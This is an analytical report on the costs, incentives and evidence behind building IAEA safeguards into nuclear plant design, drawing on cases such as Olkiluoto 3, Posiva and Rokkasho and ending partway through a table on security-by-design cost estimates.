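# Costs, Incentives and Resistance in Safeguards-by-Design

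## What safeguards-by-design asks for, and from whom

Safeguards-by-design means planning for international nuclear inspection while engineers are still designing a plant. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that a state's civil nuclear material does not go into weapons. Their cameras, seals and radiation detectors need space, power and cables, and project teams have usually dealt with these needs late. *International Safeguards in the Design of Nuclear Reactors* (2014), an IAEA guide for designers and operators, describes a history of fitting safeguards into existing plants and suggests that this may have led design teams to think the subject lay outside their job. Under safeguards-by-design, the team treats inspection as a requirement alongside safety and operations, from the first planning stage through construction, later modifications and closure.

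No treaty requires safeguards-by-design, though a state may write parts of it into its own rules. Whitlock (2024), in *Basic Principles of Safeguards by Design*, calls it a voluntary best practice that leaves a state's existing obligations unchanged but starts the discussion of them earlier. The IAEA describes it in its reactor guide as "at its core a dialogue, not a set of specifications". A project team therefore cannot fail it the way it can fail a licensing review.

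Security-by-design applies the same early planning against a different adversary. Guards, barriers and alarms are there to stop thieves, saboteurs and terrorists, and the state sets the rules for these measures. International safeguards treat the state itself as the possible culprit. *Improving the Safeguardability of Nuclear Facilities* (Bjornard, Bari and colleagues, 2009) notes that the IAEA has treaty authority to apply safeguards but only an advisory role in security. American writing on the subject often combines the two. Bjornard's group did so deliberately, arguing that IAEA inspectors verify accounts produced by the state's own control system, so a designer who neglects the national system undermines the international one. That is a fair argument for planning both at once, though they remain separate obligations.

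The effort under this name began in fiscal year 2008, when the US National Nuclear Security Administration, as part of its Next Generation Safeguards Initiative, and the Department of Energy's nuclear energy office paid a team from several national laboratories to define a process. *Institutionalizing Safeguards-by-Design* (Bjornard, Alexander and colleagues, 2009), an interim report, describes that process. In October 2008 the IAEA held a workshop in Vienna for member states, the European Commission and industry. The participants used the term in its narrower sense, covering only IAEA safeguards, and asked for design guidelines for each type of plant. The first volume of the resulting series, the IAEA's *International Safeguards in Nuclear Facility Design and Construction* (2013), covers general principles; volumes on reactors, fuel fabrication, enrichment and reprocessing followed. Whitlock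 traces the practice further back, to Canada's CANDU reactors from the late 1970s and to Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, where the operator, the state authority and the IAEA developed inspection systems alongside the plant from the late 1980s.

### What the inspectors verify

Non-nuclear-weapon states that join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements follow an IAEA template, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972). Under them, a state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The agency tries to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. A plant's design mostly affects how well the agency can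 detect the first two.

Part of the inspectors' job is to compare the plant building with the description the state has supplied. They start early, and at a reactor they may photograph the concrete forms before the pour. Later they walk through with detailed plans, looking for anything the drawings omit, such as undeclared sub-basements and pipe chases.

The rest of what safeguards-by-design asks for concerns nuclear material accounting. The accounts are based on material balance areas, zones where all material entering, leaving or held inside can be determined. Within them the agency sets key measurement points. An ordinary light water reactor has three for inventory (the fresh fuel store, the core and the spent fuel store) and four for flow, two of which cover fuel crossing the plant boundary. About once a year, generally during a shutdown, inspectors compare the actual contents with the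 accounting records.

Reactors of this kind are easier to safeguard because their fuel arrives in discrete assemblies that people can number and count. In plants that handle loose material, such as reprocessing plants, workers can split and combine batches and change their chemical form, and the IAEA generally verifies these plants more intensively.

Inspectors are absent on most days, and a state could use that time to swap a real fuel assembly for a dummy and falsify the record, or to put undeclared uranium into the core to breed plutonium. Cameras and seals monitor the material between inspections. If they show that nobody has touched an item since the last inspection, which is called maintaining continuity of knowledge, inspectors don't need to measure it again.

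### What has to fit in the building

The basic needs of safeguards equipment are space, uninterruptible power and a data line. At a reactor, cameras go in the reactor hall and above the fuel ponds, sometimes with temporary ones during refuelling. Seals go on important fuel transfer channels and on containment penetrations, the openings through the wall of the reactor building. Cameras need adequate light, a clear view and access for technicians. A standard IAEA surveillance unit stores its own data, has a local battery and sits in an enclosure that reveals tampering. It can also send pictures or reports on its condition off-site.

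*Implementing Safeguards-by-Design* (Bjornard, Bean and colleagues, 2010) gives designers a minimum list: space, mains and emergency backup power, data transmission (with any special protocols or tamper resistance) and penetrations for cables. Whitlock gives even more modest examples, including wall brackets, conduits, instrument cabinets and points where an inspector can attach a seal. These are cheap to include while the drawings can still be changed. After the design freeze, when changing the layout and infrastructure becomes very expensive, adding the same bracket or hole in the wall means a retrofit.

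Every opening in the containment is a possible way out for fuel, so the IAEA advises keeping openings few. But the agency's own cables also have to pass through walls. A designer who knows about both needs can plan for them in the same drawing.

Layout can matter more than equipment. Where internal structures block the view, inspectors need several cameras instead of one. In a CANDU reactor, the operator refuels while the plant is running, and inspectors cannot reach the fuel until it arrives in the spent fuel bay. The standard design therefore includes fuel bundle counters and core discharge monitors.

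A designer cannot get a full safeguards specification at the outset. Since the early 1990s the IAEA has moved from using nearly identical measures at plants of one type towards tailoring them to each state, so the same reactor model may meet different arrangements in two countries. Equipment also changes over a plant's life. The agency advises designers to provide general capacity. Nobody can fix a camera's position before the layout is settled, but a designer can learn early which activities a camera must cover, and can run power and data lines through the plant with spare capacity.

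### Who owes what to whom

Five parties take part, and their formal duties are uneven.

| Party | Part in the project | Formal duty under safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Designs and sells the plant | None to the IAEA |
| Operator | Owns or runs the plant and holds the licence | Keeps material accounts and passes records and design information to the state authority |
| State authority | Accounts for nuclear material nationally and deals with the IAEA | Sends design information and accounting reports to the IAEA |
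| National regulator | Licenses the plant and enforces national rules | Answers to national law; in some countries it is also the state authority |
| IAEA | Verifies what the state declares | Must limit its demands and its interference in the plant |

The treaty obligation lies on the state, which under a comprehensive safeguards agreement must submit preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a plant, authorise construction or modify an existing plant. National law passes this duty on to the operator. For example, draft UK regulations from 2026 would require the operator of a repurposed plant to declare preliminary design information to the nuclear regulator as soon as the decision to repurpose it is made.

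Poirier, Whitlock and colleagues state in *Supporting Nuclear Growth Through Safeguards by Design* that designers and vendors have no comparable legal obligation, although the vendor's engineers decide the facility's layout. A vendor may work on a standard design before any customer has picked a site, and until then there is no host state whose authority could act as the official contact with the IAEA. When designer and operator are in different countries, each may answer to a different state authority.

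The IAEA also cannot simply demand the drawings. Under its own model text, it may require only the minimum information it needs and must avoid undue interference in plant operations. Vendors that disclose more, or disclose earlier, do so as a favour or out of self-interest.

Nuclear-weapon states are an exception. The United States offers the IAEA a list of eligible plants, about 265 of them in 2009, and sends the formal design questionnaire for a plant only after the agency selects it. At that time the IAEA had no American commercial plant under safeguards, according to Bjornard and colleagues in the laboratories' interim report. An American vendor could therefore design plants for its home market that the IAEA never inspects.

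### From first plans to operation

Large nuclear projects go through much the same stages, though the names vary. In the pre-conceptual stage, the project team decides what to build, at what size and on what rough budget. By the end of that stage, a non-nuclear-weapon state would tell the IAEA that it intends to build. In their 2010 report, Bjornard and colleagues want safeguards specialists on the team from the start of this stage, with the national and IAEA requirements already in hand. They also propose that the team keep a Safeguards Effectiveness Report, a running record of those requirements and how the design meets them.

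Conceptual design comes next and matters most, because engineers choose the process and general layout at this stage, and the chance to influence either largely ends when they finish. The operator formally reports design information on a standard questionnaire, which covers the plant's location, capacity, process, material flows and measurement procedures, and the state authority forwards it. Bjornard and colleagues place this step in conceptual design, while the IAEA's reactor guide lists preparation of the questionnaire under final design. The timing is loose partly because the rule ties the state's duty to a decision to build, which can come early or late in the engineering work.

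Safeguards-by-design would remove the uncertainty by starting the exchange before the duty applies. A state can send the IAEA provisional information before anyone has decided to build, so that the agency can comment while the design is still a sketch. The state can mark which parts are conceptual, preliminary or fixed, and revise the information as the design matures.

During preliminary design, which the IAEA calls basic design, the agency can draw up initial material balance areas for the plant and propose measurement points. The designer can check whether space, power and cabling will support the instruments, and whether fuel could be diverted by any route without being observed. Bjornard and colleagues set the end of this stage as the deadline for the minimum list of infrastructure. In final design, the engineers fix dimensions and equipment, and the parties confirm that the safeguards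 instruments will work as planned. From then on, a board controls changes to the agreed design. Bjornard and colleagues would include a safeguards specialist on the board to catch changes that interfere with safeguards, such as moving a pipe in front of a camera.

During construction, inspectors visit the site and the safeguards equipment is installed. Some of it may be joint-use equipment, meaning that both the IAEA and the operator or state authority use its data. Sharing is complicated because the IAEA must still be able to reach its conclusions independently, so the parties do better to agree on the terms beforehand. The safeguards equipment can be commissioned before any nuclear material arrives, and the first material is then used to test or calibrate it. The IAEA keeps its right to check the design for as long as the plant remains under safeguards.

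The facility attachment sets out how the safeguards agreement applies to a particular plant, including what inspectors will do there, how often, with which instruments and with roughly how much effort. Typically the operator drafts it and the state authority passes it to the IAEA, which must approve it. The parties have traditionally negotiated it throughout design and construction. The IAEA writes a separate safeguards approach, an internal document that neither the state nor the operator approves, so the attachment is their main chance to influence what inspection will involve.

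Companies told the American team that they would like both documents settled by the end of preliminary design, while they can still adjust the plant. Bjornard and colleagues think this is probably feasible for established reactor types, where an earlier plant can serve as a model, and they would start discussing the attachment during conceptual design. For a large plant with a new process, they expect the text to keep changing through testing and start-up, years after the concrete is poured.

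## How a late safeguards requirement raises the cost of a plant

Suppose a project team's drawings omit two small items, the wall mount for a camera above the spent fuel pond and the penetration for its cable. The cost of this omission depends mostly on when somebody notices it.

Before the design freeze, the fix is mostly drawing work. An engineer marks the hole and the bracket, checks that no pipe or beam blocks the view, and adds the camera to the list of equipment that needs power. After the freeze, other groups have already based their work on the old drawing. A ventilation duct may occupy the cable's route. Structural engineers have to recalculate the wall because the hole would cut its reinforcing steel, and if the wall belongs to the containment, safety analysts have to review it again. The board that controls the agreed design has to approve the change. Then the team reissues every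 document that depended on the old wall design, which can include equipment specifications, construction packages and test plans.

If nobody notices that a safeguards cable must pass through a wall until the concrete has set, a crew has to drill through the wall, seal the hole around the cable, test the seal and repair anything the work disturbed. Bjornard and colleagues' 2009 interim report lists the larger costs that can follow when a design is found during construction not to meet a requirement: rework, new building work, orders for components with long delivery times, and extra interest payments. The job can be even harder after start-up, because radiation or contamination may keep workers out of some rooms.

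A late retrofit delays start-up only if it falls on the project's critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date. If the crew can drill while others are still testing the turbines, the operator pays only for the retrofit itself. If everything else is ready and the operator is waiting to bring in fuel, each day of drilling is a day without electricity sales, and interest keeps accruing on the construction loans. Safeguards work is exposed to this risk because much of it comes late, with equipment installed during construction and tested up to the arrival of nuclear material.

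To avoid such retrofits, Bjornard and colleagues in 2010 set the end of preliminary design as the deadline for reserving the items on their minimum list, which are space, power, data lines and cable penetrations. Each is cheap to reserve by then but hard to provide later. In a finished plant, other equipment already fills the floor space, and engineers have allocated the backup power to other loads. A tamper-protected data line needs its own route. The list does not include cameras, so a team can reserve all four items without knowing which model the IAEA will install.

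Late changes are a problem outside safeguards too, and some of the more careful measurements of them come from aircraft. *A Comparison of Design Decisions Made Early and Late in Development* (Tan, Otto and Wood, 2017) used seven years of records from two drone programmes at one aerospace firm to trace 58 design defects back to the decisions that caused them. It measured rework by the number of activities rather than by cost. When a defect dated from before the concept freeze, the point at which the firm settled on a basic design, fixing it in the next phase took on average 2.9 times as many activities as fixing it at once would have. Fixing such a defect after the design freeze took 15.1 times as many. The firm never fixed nine of the 58 defects because of the cost, and 13 of the other 49 needed recertification as well as new drawings.

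The direction of that result is more trustworthy than its size. It comes from one firm, and the paper gives the cost of early changes as five times that of later ones in its abstract but 13 times in its conclusion. Tan and colleagues explain that engineers could detect few of the early mistakes until they built and tested the aircraft. A missing camera mount is different. Pressure and electrical tests won't reveal it, but someone who knows what inspectors need can find it on a drawing, without a prototype, provided the IAEA has worked out its needs by then.

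### The cost-commitment curve

Advocates of early planning usually argue from a more general graph of spending over the life of a project. One line shows the money spent so far, which rises slowly at first. The other shows the money committed, meaning future spending that results from decisions already made, and it rises steeply from the start. The wide early gap between the lines is supposed to show that the cheapest stage of a project is also the most consequential.

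Bjornard and colleagues state in their 2010 report that a project has committed about 70% of its life-cycle cost by the end of conceptual design. In their 2009 interim report, choosing the concept commits 70 to 80% of that cost, when the project has spent about 8%. *Safeguards-by-Design*, a 2009 conference paper by Bjornard, Bean and colleagues, repeats the interim report's figures and concludes that safeguards specialists should join a project at the start.

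The 70% figure is credited to a cost-estimating guide from the US Department of Energy (DOE). The relevant chapter, *Life-Cycle Cost Estimate* (1997), gives only one figure in its text for the share of cost already committed. That figure is 95% at the end of research and development, just before production or operation begins and much later than the end of conceptual design. The 70% may well lie on the same curve, but the text cites no study for any point on it. The chapter then gives a cost breakdown for a typical military communications system, in which 27 to 28 dollars go on production and 60 to 66 on operation and support for every 7 to 12 spent on research and development. It has no such breakdown for a nuclear plant.

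The other version is credited to the 2007 handbook of the International Council on Systems Engineering, a professional body. Its 8% fits poorly with other numbers in the interim report, where conceptual design often takes 1 to 10% of the design budget and engineering may take 20 to 50% of the cost of bringing a first-of-a-kind plant to the start of operation. Multiplying the upper ends gives 5% of that cost, so conceptual design would take well under 8% of life-cycle cost once decades of operation are included. This widens the gap between spending and commitment, which if anything helps the advocates, but it also suggests that the handbook's figures describe engineering projects in general.

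Similar figures appear in unrelated fields. *Are 80 percent of lifecycle costs predestined by PDR?* (2020), a post on the defence procurement blog Acquisition Talk, discusses a military version, in which a programme has determined about 80% of its life-cycle cost by the preliminary design review and about 90% by the later critical design review. The passage introduces the 80% with "studies have shown". Cluett's *Life cycle costing-design to cost concepts*, in a brewers' technical journal, gives 70% at the concept stage, 20% during design and construction, and 10% afterwards.

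Ulrich and Pearson (1993), in *Does Product Design Really Determine 80% of Manufacturing Cost?*, looked for evidence of a closely related claim, that design determines 70 to 90% of a product's manufacturing cost, and found little. They traced one textbook's figure to an internal study at Ford, where an employee told them it had been "just an informal survey". Another reference led to engineers at Rolls-Royce who had analysed 2,000 part drawings and found that 80% of the opportunities to cut costs, rather than 80% of total cost, depended on changing the part's design. Ulrich and Pearson also doubted that the claim had a clear meaning. On one common reading, the lowest possible manufacturing cost of a finished design is 80% of the highest possible, but there is no highest possible cost, since a factory can always be run worse.

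They then took apart 18 drip coffee makers and modelled what each would cost to make in different factories. Over the range of factories they assumed, cost varied slightly less with the design than with the factory. *Design determines 70% of cost*, a later review, also disputes the figure and argues that design tools should take more account of the business activities that come after design. Neither tested life-cycle cost, so neither refutes the nuclear version, but they show how a percentage can become standard in engineering without a measurement behind it.

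Tan and colleagues read their aircraft data as support for the rule, because decisions made before the design freeze accounted for 86% of the expected rework. Decisions made before the concept freeze accounted for 33.5%, and those made between the concept freeze and the design freeze for 52.7%. The comparison with Bjornard and colleagues' 70% is loose, because their figure is for life-cycle cost rather than rework. Still, this evidence favours working carefully right up to the design freeze over treating the end of conceptual design as the decisive moment.

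The bigger difficulty is that even a correct curve would measure the wrong quantity. It describes the plant's total cost, most of which has nothing to do with safeguards. Choosing a reactor type, for example, commits a team to decades of fuel and staff costs, whether or not it plans for safeguards. The case for early safeguards planning depends on how much more a particular feature costs when it is added late rather than early, which the commitment curve doesn't show. The curve is more relevant to the choice of process and general layout, which can determine how much inspection a plant needs for its whole life. For brackets and cable holes, Bjornard and colleagues' own deadline falls a full design stage after the point where their curve reaches 70%.

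The same caution applies to front-end loading, the practice of doing more engineering before the main commitment. In the version that Bjornard and colleagues describe, a project spends about 20% of its overall budget on early design during the conceptual phase. They cite industry statistics that support savings of 6 to 23% of total project cost, but those savings come from settling all the requirements early. Estimating how much could come from safeguards alone requires project records, which the next section covers.

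### Building a feature in, or paying for inspection work

Life-cycle cost analysis is the standard way to compare a feature that costs money now with one that costs money later. DOE's *Cost Estimating Guide* (2011) defines life-cycle cost as the sum of all costs, direct and indirect, one-off and recurring, from design to final disposal. For buildings, the US General Services Administration adds up initial investment, energy, water, operation, maintenance and repair, and replacement, then subtracts any value remaining at the end. The analyst converts every item to its present value, the amount that would cover it if invested today at a chosen rate of return, called the discount rate.

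DOE's 1997 chapter illustrates the method with four cars, each kept for four years, at a discount rate of 10%. One costs $24,000, with free maintenance and a high resale value, and another costs $17,000. Over the four years the $24,000 car costs slightly less, at $22,287 against $22,585, but the order would reverse if its resale price were $400 lower. DOE lists this kind of weakness among the method's limits, noting that estimates made early in a project have a wide range of accuracy and that the results are highly sensitive to changing requirements.

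Safeguards can be built into a plant, which adds to capital cost, or carried out through inspection work, which adds to operating cost. Bjornard and colleagues' 2010 report counts among the operating costs the inspections themselves, stocktaking and sampling, records and reports, equipment maintenance, and cleaning out process lines to measure their contents. Operations may also have to slow down or stop while inspectors work. A layout that gives one camera a clear view of a whole storage pond might avoid the need to install and maintain a second camera for the life of the plant. The total should also include the IAEA's own costs, though whoever pays for the layout has little reason to count them.

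Whether a feature earns back its cost depends on how often inspectors visit. They can come as often as monthly to plants that handle plutonium or highly enriched uranium. They may visit power reactors only quarterly or annually, so the same feature saves money on fewer visits.

Whether building in a safeguards feature saves the owner money also depends heavily on the discount rate. In a hypothetical example, a feature costs 2 million to build in and saves 100,000 a year in inspection work for 50 years, with prices unchanged. The savings add up to 5 million before discounting. At a discount rate of 3%, their present value is about 2.6 million, so the feature is worth building. At 10%, it is about 1 million, so the owner would do better to leave the feature out and pay for the inspection work.

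### A worked example

The decision about the camera mount and its penetration is simpler, because the main uncertainty is whether the plant will need them. The following numbers are invented. Providing for them early costs 0.3 million. Retrofitting them costs 3 million and delays the start of operation by five days, which adds 5 million at 1 million a day. The team thinks there is a 50% chance that the IAEA will need them.

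If the team leaves the feature out and the IAEA needs it, the bill is 8 million. Half the time nothing happens, so the expected cost of waiting is 4 million, against a certain 0.3 million for acting early. The general rule is that early provision pays when

*E* < *p* × (*R* + *D*)

where *E* is the cost of early provision, *p* the chance that the feature is needed, *R* the cost of the retrofit and *D* the cost of the delay. The break-even chance is *E* / (*R* + *D*), here 0.3 / 8, or 3.75%. Above that, the team should provide for the feature even though it will probably go unused. The formula also discourages providing for everything. A feature with a 1% chance of being needed has an expected late cost of only 80,000, and spending 0.3 million on it would be a waste.

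The result depends heavily on the delay, which accounts for 5 million of the 8 million. If the crew can do the retrofit without delaying other work, the break-even chance rises to 10%.

Discounting weakens the result further, because the team pays for early provision during design and for the retrofit years later. DOE's method first raises a future cost by expected price increases and then discounts it. With the rates from the car example, 4% for prices and 10% for discounting, a bill of 8 million at today's prices due in eight years has a present value of about 5.1 million, which raises the break-even chance to 5.9%. If the IAEA asks for the feature only after 20 years, the break-even chance rises to about 11.5%.

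So far the example has assumed that the team provides the right thing. It may not. The mount may face the wrong way by the time the layout settles, or the IAEA may change its approach and want a radiation detector in another room. Let *q* be the chance that the early provision suits what the IAEA eventually asks for. When it doesn't, the owner pays for both the unused provision and the full retrofit. Early provision then pays only when

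*E* < *p* × *q* × (*R* + *D*)

and at an even chance of a good fit, the break-even chance doubles to 7.5%. The table puts these changes side by side and then combines them.

| Case (invented numbers, in millions) | Present value of the late bill | Chance that the provision fits | Break-even chance of need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8.0 | 100% | 3.75% |
| Retrofit causes no delay | 3.0 | 100% | 10% |
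| Late bill falls due in eight years | 5.1 | 100% | 5.9% |
| Provision may not fit | 8.0 | 50% | 7.5% |
| No delay, eight years, provision may not fit | 1.9 | 50% | 31% |
| No delay, eight years, fit unlikely | 1.9 | 25% | 63% |

With any one of these corrections, early provision is still much cheaper on average at the assumed 50% chance of need. Together they raise the break-even chance to 31%, so early provision is still cheaper, but by much less. If the early provision also has only a 25% chance of fitting what the IAEA wants, the break-even chance rises to 63% and waiting is cheaper. The large advantage in the starting case therefore depends on assuming that start-up is delayed, that future costs are not discounted and that the team correctly guesses what the IAEA will want.

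The formula also gives the value of flexibility. In the starting case, raising the chance of a good fit from 50% to 90% is worth up to 1.6 million, more than five times the cost of the provision itself. This favours spare conduit, spare power and clear wall space over a mount in a guessed position, in line with the IAEA's advice to provide general capacity. Spare holes in the containment are less worthwhile because the cost of providing them early goes beyond making the holes. The operator has to keep each one sealed for the life of the plant, and inspectors have to treat it as a possible way out for fuel.

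## What cost studies and project records show about the savings

At the IAEA's Vienna workshop in October 2008, plant designers supported safeguards-by-design but "sought quantitative demonstration of overall cost reduction", according to *International Development of Safeguards and Security by Design of Nuclear Facilities and Processes* (Hebditch, Third and colleagues, 2010), a UK Atomic Energy Authority review. Participants also hoped the new process would fit within existing national licensing and not lengthen projects. By 2010, according to the review, industry expected safeguards-by-design to produce a better plant and save the operator money.

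The designers were in effect asking to compare the total cost of a plant with early safeguards planning to that of the same plant, or a very similar one, without it. Records of expensive retrofits would not be enough to show whether early planning saves money overall, because early planning costs money too and some early provision goes unused. For a single feature, answering the question would mean putting real values into the break-even formula.

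The workshop divided plants into existing, evolutionary and developmental ones. It expected safeguards-by-design to have its greatest effect on developmental plants, where new technology calls for new inspection methods. Those plants have no predecessor, built without safeguards-by-design, to compare them with. Evolutionary reactors have predecessors, but the expected gain is smaller and so harder to separate from the effects of other differences between the two projects.

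Four years later, Seward, Wood and colleagues (2012) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, asked in *Evaluation of a Business Case for Safeguards by Design in Nuclear Power Reactors* whether reactor designers have compelling economic incentives to make safeguards-by-design their standard practice. The abstract names the Office of Nuclear Safeguards and Security as the funder and notes that many discussions and papers had already accepted the idea as beneficial. It gives no method, figure or finding, so it is not evidence for or against the savings. The question is also narrower than the workshop's, because a plant can cost less over its whole life while its designer earns nothing extra.

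In 2024 the IAEA still had difficulty making designers aware of the benefits of safeguards by design, including the economic ones, according to *Safeguards by Design for SMRs* (2024), a paper on small modular reactors from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). The paper says this is partly because so many companies are now designing advanced reactors. But treating this as a problem of awareness assumes the benefits have been established, which the designers in 2008 were questioning.

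Some vendors already see a financial reason to plan for safeguards early. Bredenkamp, who spoke for a reactor company in an IAEA article, said that retrofitting safeguards "gets costly" if a company builds a demonstration plant without thinking about them, because a finished microreactor has little room for extra wiring or sensors. This is plausible, and his company might have to pay for such a retrofit, but he was describing a cost the company expects, not one it has incurred.

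### Olkiluoto 3 and Posiva

*Safeguards by Design* (STUK and FANC, 2022) describes two well-known cases from Finland, one of late planning and one of early planning. STUK and FANC, the Finnish and Belgian nuclear regulators, wrote the white paper after a joint online workshop in April 2021. In their experience, fitting cameras and seals late is expensive and difficult, and in extreme cases it can delay the start of a reactor.

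STUK and FANC give the Olkiluoto 3 power reactor as an example of late planning. Some seals ended up in places that are hard to reach, and strict IT security rules made it difficult to send safeguards data off the site. STUK and FANC do not estimate the cost of either problem or claim that either one delayed the reactor.

Early planning would more clearly have helped with the seals than with the data link. Inspectors have to get to a badly placed seal every time they check it, so the extra work recurs for as long as the seal stays there. Somebody could have spotted the problem on a drawing, as with a missing camera mount. For the data link, early planning could have reserved a separate line and given the parties more time to agree on how to protect it, but the IT rules would still have applied. Some of the difficulty would probably have arisen anyway, and the white paper gives no way to tell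 how much.

The Finnish authorities found the Olkiluoto 3 case persuasive and drew on it when they later changed their rules. This is useful evidence of how seriously people close to the project took its problems, but it does not show designers what those problems cost.

The Belgian example concerns a fuel fabrication plant whose operator did not apply safeguards-by-design while the plant was running. Plants that handle loose material always show some difference between the quantity in the books and the quantity that staff can measure, known as material unaccounted for. As a result of the operator's neglect, the accumulated difference was harder to explain at the end of decommissioning. Life-cycle cost analysis would have given the operator little reason to prevent this. At a discount rate of 10%, a bill of 1 million due in 40 years has a present value of about 22,000. Even at 3% it is only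 about 307,000.

Finland's spent fuel disposal project, for which the company Posiva is responsible, is an example of early planning. It includes a plant that seals spent fuel into containers and a repository deep underground. STUK and FANC report that safeguards-by-design plays a central role in the project's design and construction. Even so, Posiva revised the plant design twice after applying for its licence, and the detailed plan for safeguards equipment had to change with it.

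At Posiva, the safeguards plan changed on paper, together with the rest of the design, so nobody had to drill into finished walls. But specialists had to do the detailed planning more than once, whereas a team that waited would have done it once. To tell whether early planning saved money overall, we would need the hours spent on each revision and the price of the retrofits it avoided. The case does show that an early provision may fail to fit even when the designer, the state authority and the IAEA are in contact, which is another reason to reserve general capacity first.

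STUK and FANC describe other early efforts in Belgium. Before design began on new spent fuel stores at the Doel and Tihange power stations, FANC sent the operator a note setting out its expectations for safety, security and safeguards. The operator answered with a file of design options, which it also used to explain the safeguards constraints to its designers and vendors. These projects show that regulators and operators can discuss safeguards early, but they were still too recent to show what this saved.

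The regulators also chose their cases to promote safeguards-by-design, which both favour and say they want to make better known. The projects they describe that dealt with safeguards late went badly, while those that started early are going well. They do not discuss any plant where a team fitted the cameras late and few problems followed, although including such plants would lower the average cost of waiting.

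### Rokkasho

The Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan has a much fuller record. Reprocessing plants dissolve spent fuel to recover uranium and plutonium, and Rokkasho is planned to process spent fuel containing up to 800 tonnes of uranium a year.

*Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes a time when an operator had to send the IAEA design information only six months before startup. By then the plant was already built, so any inspection equipment had to be retrofitted. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) covers Japan's Tokai plant, which began operating in 1978 and handles about 100 tonnes a year. The IAEA had little or no say in its early design. When the agency drew up an improvement plan in 1987, it acknowledged that the first retrofits had been either unusable or inadequate. Calculations of the cost of waiting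 usually assume that a retrofit works the first time, but at Tokai the operator and the IAEA had to strengthen or replace theirs.

Planning for Rokkasho started much earlier. The IAEA began working on the plant in 1987, and talks with the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), followed in 1988. From 1988 to 1992, more than 50 experts from five countries, the European Commission and the IAEA met in the Large Scale Reprocessing (LASCAR) forum, which the Japanese government largely funded. They recommended early submission of design information, near-real-time accounting, computerised data collection and an on-site laboratory for the inspectors' samples.

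*Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2019), a conference paper by staff of JNFL and the American firm Orano Federal Services, explains that JNFL also studied how to build inspection requirements into the design of the process, partly to reduce its own costs of installing and maintaining equipment. The company adopted signal splitting, a form of joint-use equipment in which one instrument sends its reading to both the operator and the inspectors.

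Signal splitting can remove the need for a second detector and the space and cabling it would take up, but the IAEA then has to make sure that nobody can alter the signal before it reaches the inspectors. The LASCAR experts preferred independent instruments and accepted shared ones where money or space ran short, so this saving came with weaker evidence and extra work to protect it.

Early talks did not guarantee early answers. Johnson and Ehinger report that the IAEA received the preliminary design at a very early stage, which should have left time to adapt the plant. But JNFL's contracts made changes very difficult, so the design was nearly fixed for anyone outside the contract while the engineers still had years of work left. The IAEA also could not yet say in detail what it needed, because it had not settled its own approach.

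Early work can itself be expensive. Before installing the tank where operators make the first accurate measurement of the dissolved fuel, the Japanese side built an exact copy at a demonstration facility to learn how the tank would behave. This full-size copy was a much larger provision than the wall brackets and cable holes that advocates of early planning often mention. Commissioning still revealed problems, and the tank's interior needed changes that Johnson and Ehinger call costly and time-consuming. They recommend such trials anyway.

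Johnson and Ehinger judge that the IAEA started its software for collecting and evaluating inspection data much too late. JNFL had to change the format of its declarations and how it transmitted them. Johnson and Ehinger say that designing data systems for a nearly finished plant was costly and frustrating for the operator, the state authority and the IAEA, and that the results were still disappointing. This is the best evidence in the Rokkasho record for the benefit of acting sooner, because the work was necessary in any case and the lateness caused the rework.

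Some omissions were nearly permanent. The IAEA identified a little under 100 vessels as relevant to safeguards, and its inspectors took part in calibrating them. Some of this work used temporary equipment inside concrete cells that JNFL would later seal. Future checks have to use external lines, which may not be the ones used for the first calibration. Johnson and Ehinger recommend building permanent calibration systems into future plants. Adding them after a cell is closed and contaminated may not be possible at a reasonable price.

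Comparing the costs of Tokai as a "late" case and Rokkasho as an "early" one would show very little about the savings. Rokkasho is eight times larger, its builders used later technology, and the IAEA asked more of it. The LASCAR forum also recommended measures that proved more expensive and technically harder than its members had expected, so the early planning added costs.

Negotiating the safeguards was also an expense. Safeguards at Rokkasho began on 31 March 2006, 18 years after the talks started, and the IAEA approved an integrated approach for the plant in June 2008. In *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, Ehinger and Johnson warn operators to expect a long negotiation, made harder by the constant turnover of IAEA staff. Johnson, Iwamoto and colleagues, who include people from the IAEA, JNFL and Japan's material control centre, believe the parties could not have reached agreement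 without close collaboration (*Collaboration Between the IAEA, Japan State Authorities, and JNFL*, 2016). The total cost of early planning should include staff time over those two decades.

The main savings were supposed to come during operation, through lower maintenance costs and easier inspections. The 2019 paper by JNFL and Orano still referred to the plant's operation in the future tense, so more than 30 years after the first talks, nobody could have measured those savings.

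The American accounts are credible because Johnson and Ehinger want safeguards-by-design to succeed and still report that the IAEA was unready and that early testing missed problems. Their evidence is good on how things went wrong but weaker on how much money earlier action would have saved, because estimating that means comparing the real Rokkasho with a version that nobody built.

One reported saving required no construction. At WAK, a small German reprocessing plant that ran from 1971 to 1990, the operator gave inspectors open access to the files they required, which reduced the operator's own work and let the inspectors record data faster.

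### The numbers from security-by-design

Dollar figures are easier to find for security-by-design than for safeguards-by-design. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has published several security-by-design studies, but they cover guards, fences and sensors and not IAEA verification, a limit that Nelson, Jain and Huning (2023) state in *Security by Design*.

*Security by Design Business Case Development* (Nelson, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest of these studies. Its best-known calculation estimates about $14 million in avoidable costs for a plant budgeted at $1 billion. It applies an average overrun of 98% for past American plants, which brings the final cost to $1.98 billion. Using the causes of design changes in Aslam's 2019 review of construction projects, it estimates that designers may be responsible for up to 72.9% of those changes, counting changes by contractors whom the designer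 manages. Multiplying the final cost by that share gives $1.44 billion, which the study calls the designer's potential liability. It then assumes that 1% of this liability relates to security, which it describes as conservatively low, to reach the $14 million.

The team mistakenly applied the designer's share to the whole cost of the plant instead of the $0.98 billion overrun. Correcting this halves the $14 million estimate to about $7 million. Even the corrected figure assumes that design changes caused the entire overrun, although plants also run over budget for other reasons. Nelson and colleagues quote a more direct estimate from the same review, in which design changes affect 2.1% to 21.5% of total construction cost even in well-managed projects. The table shows how the $14 million changes under each reading.

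| Cost blamed on design changes, for a plant budgeted at $1 billion | Amount | Designer's share (72.9%) | Security's assumed 1% |
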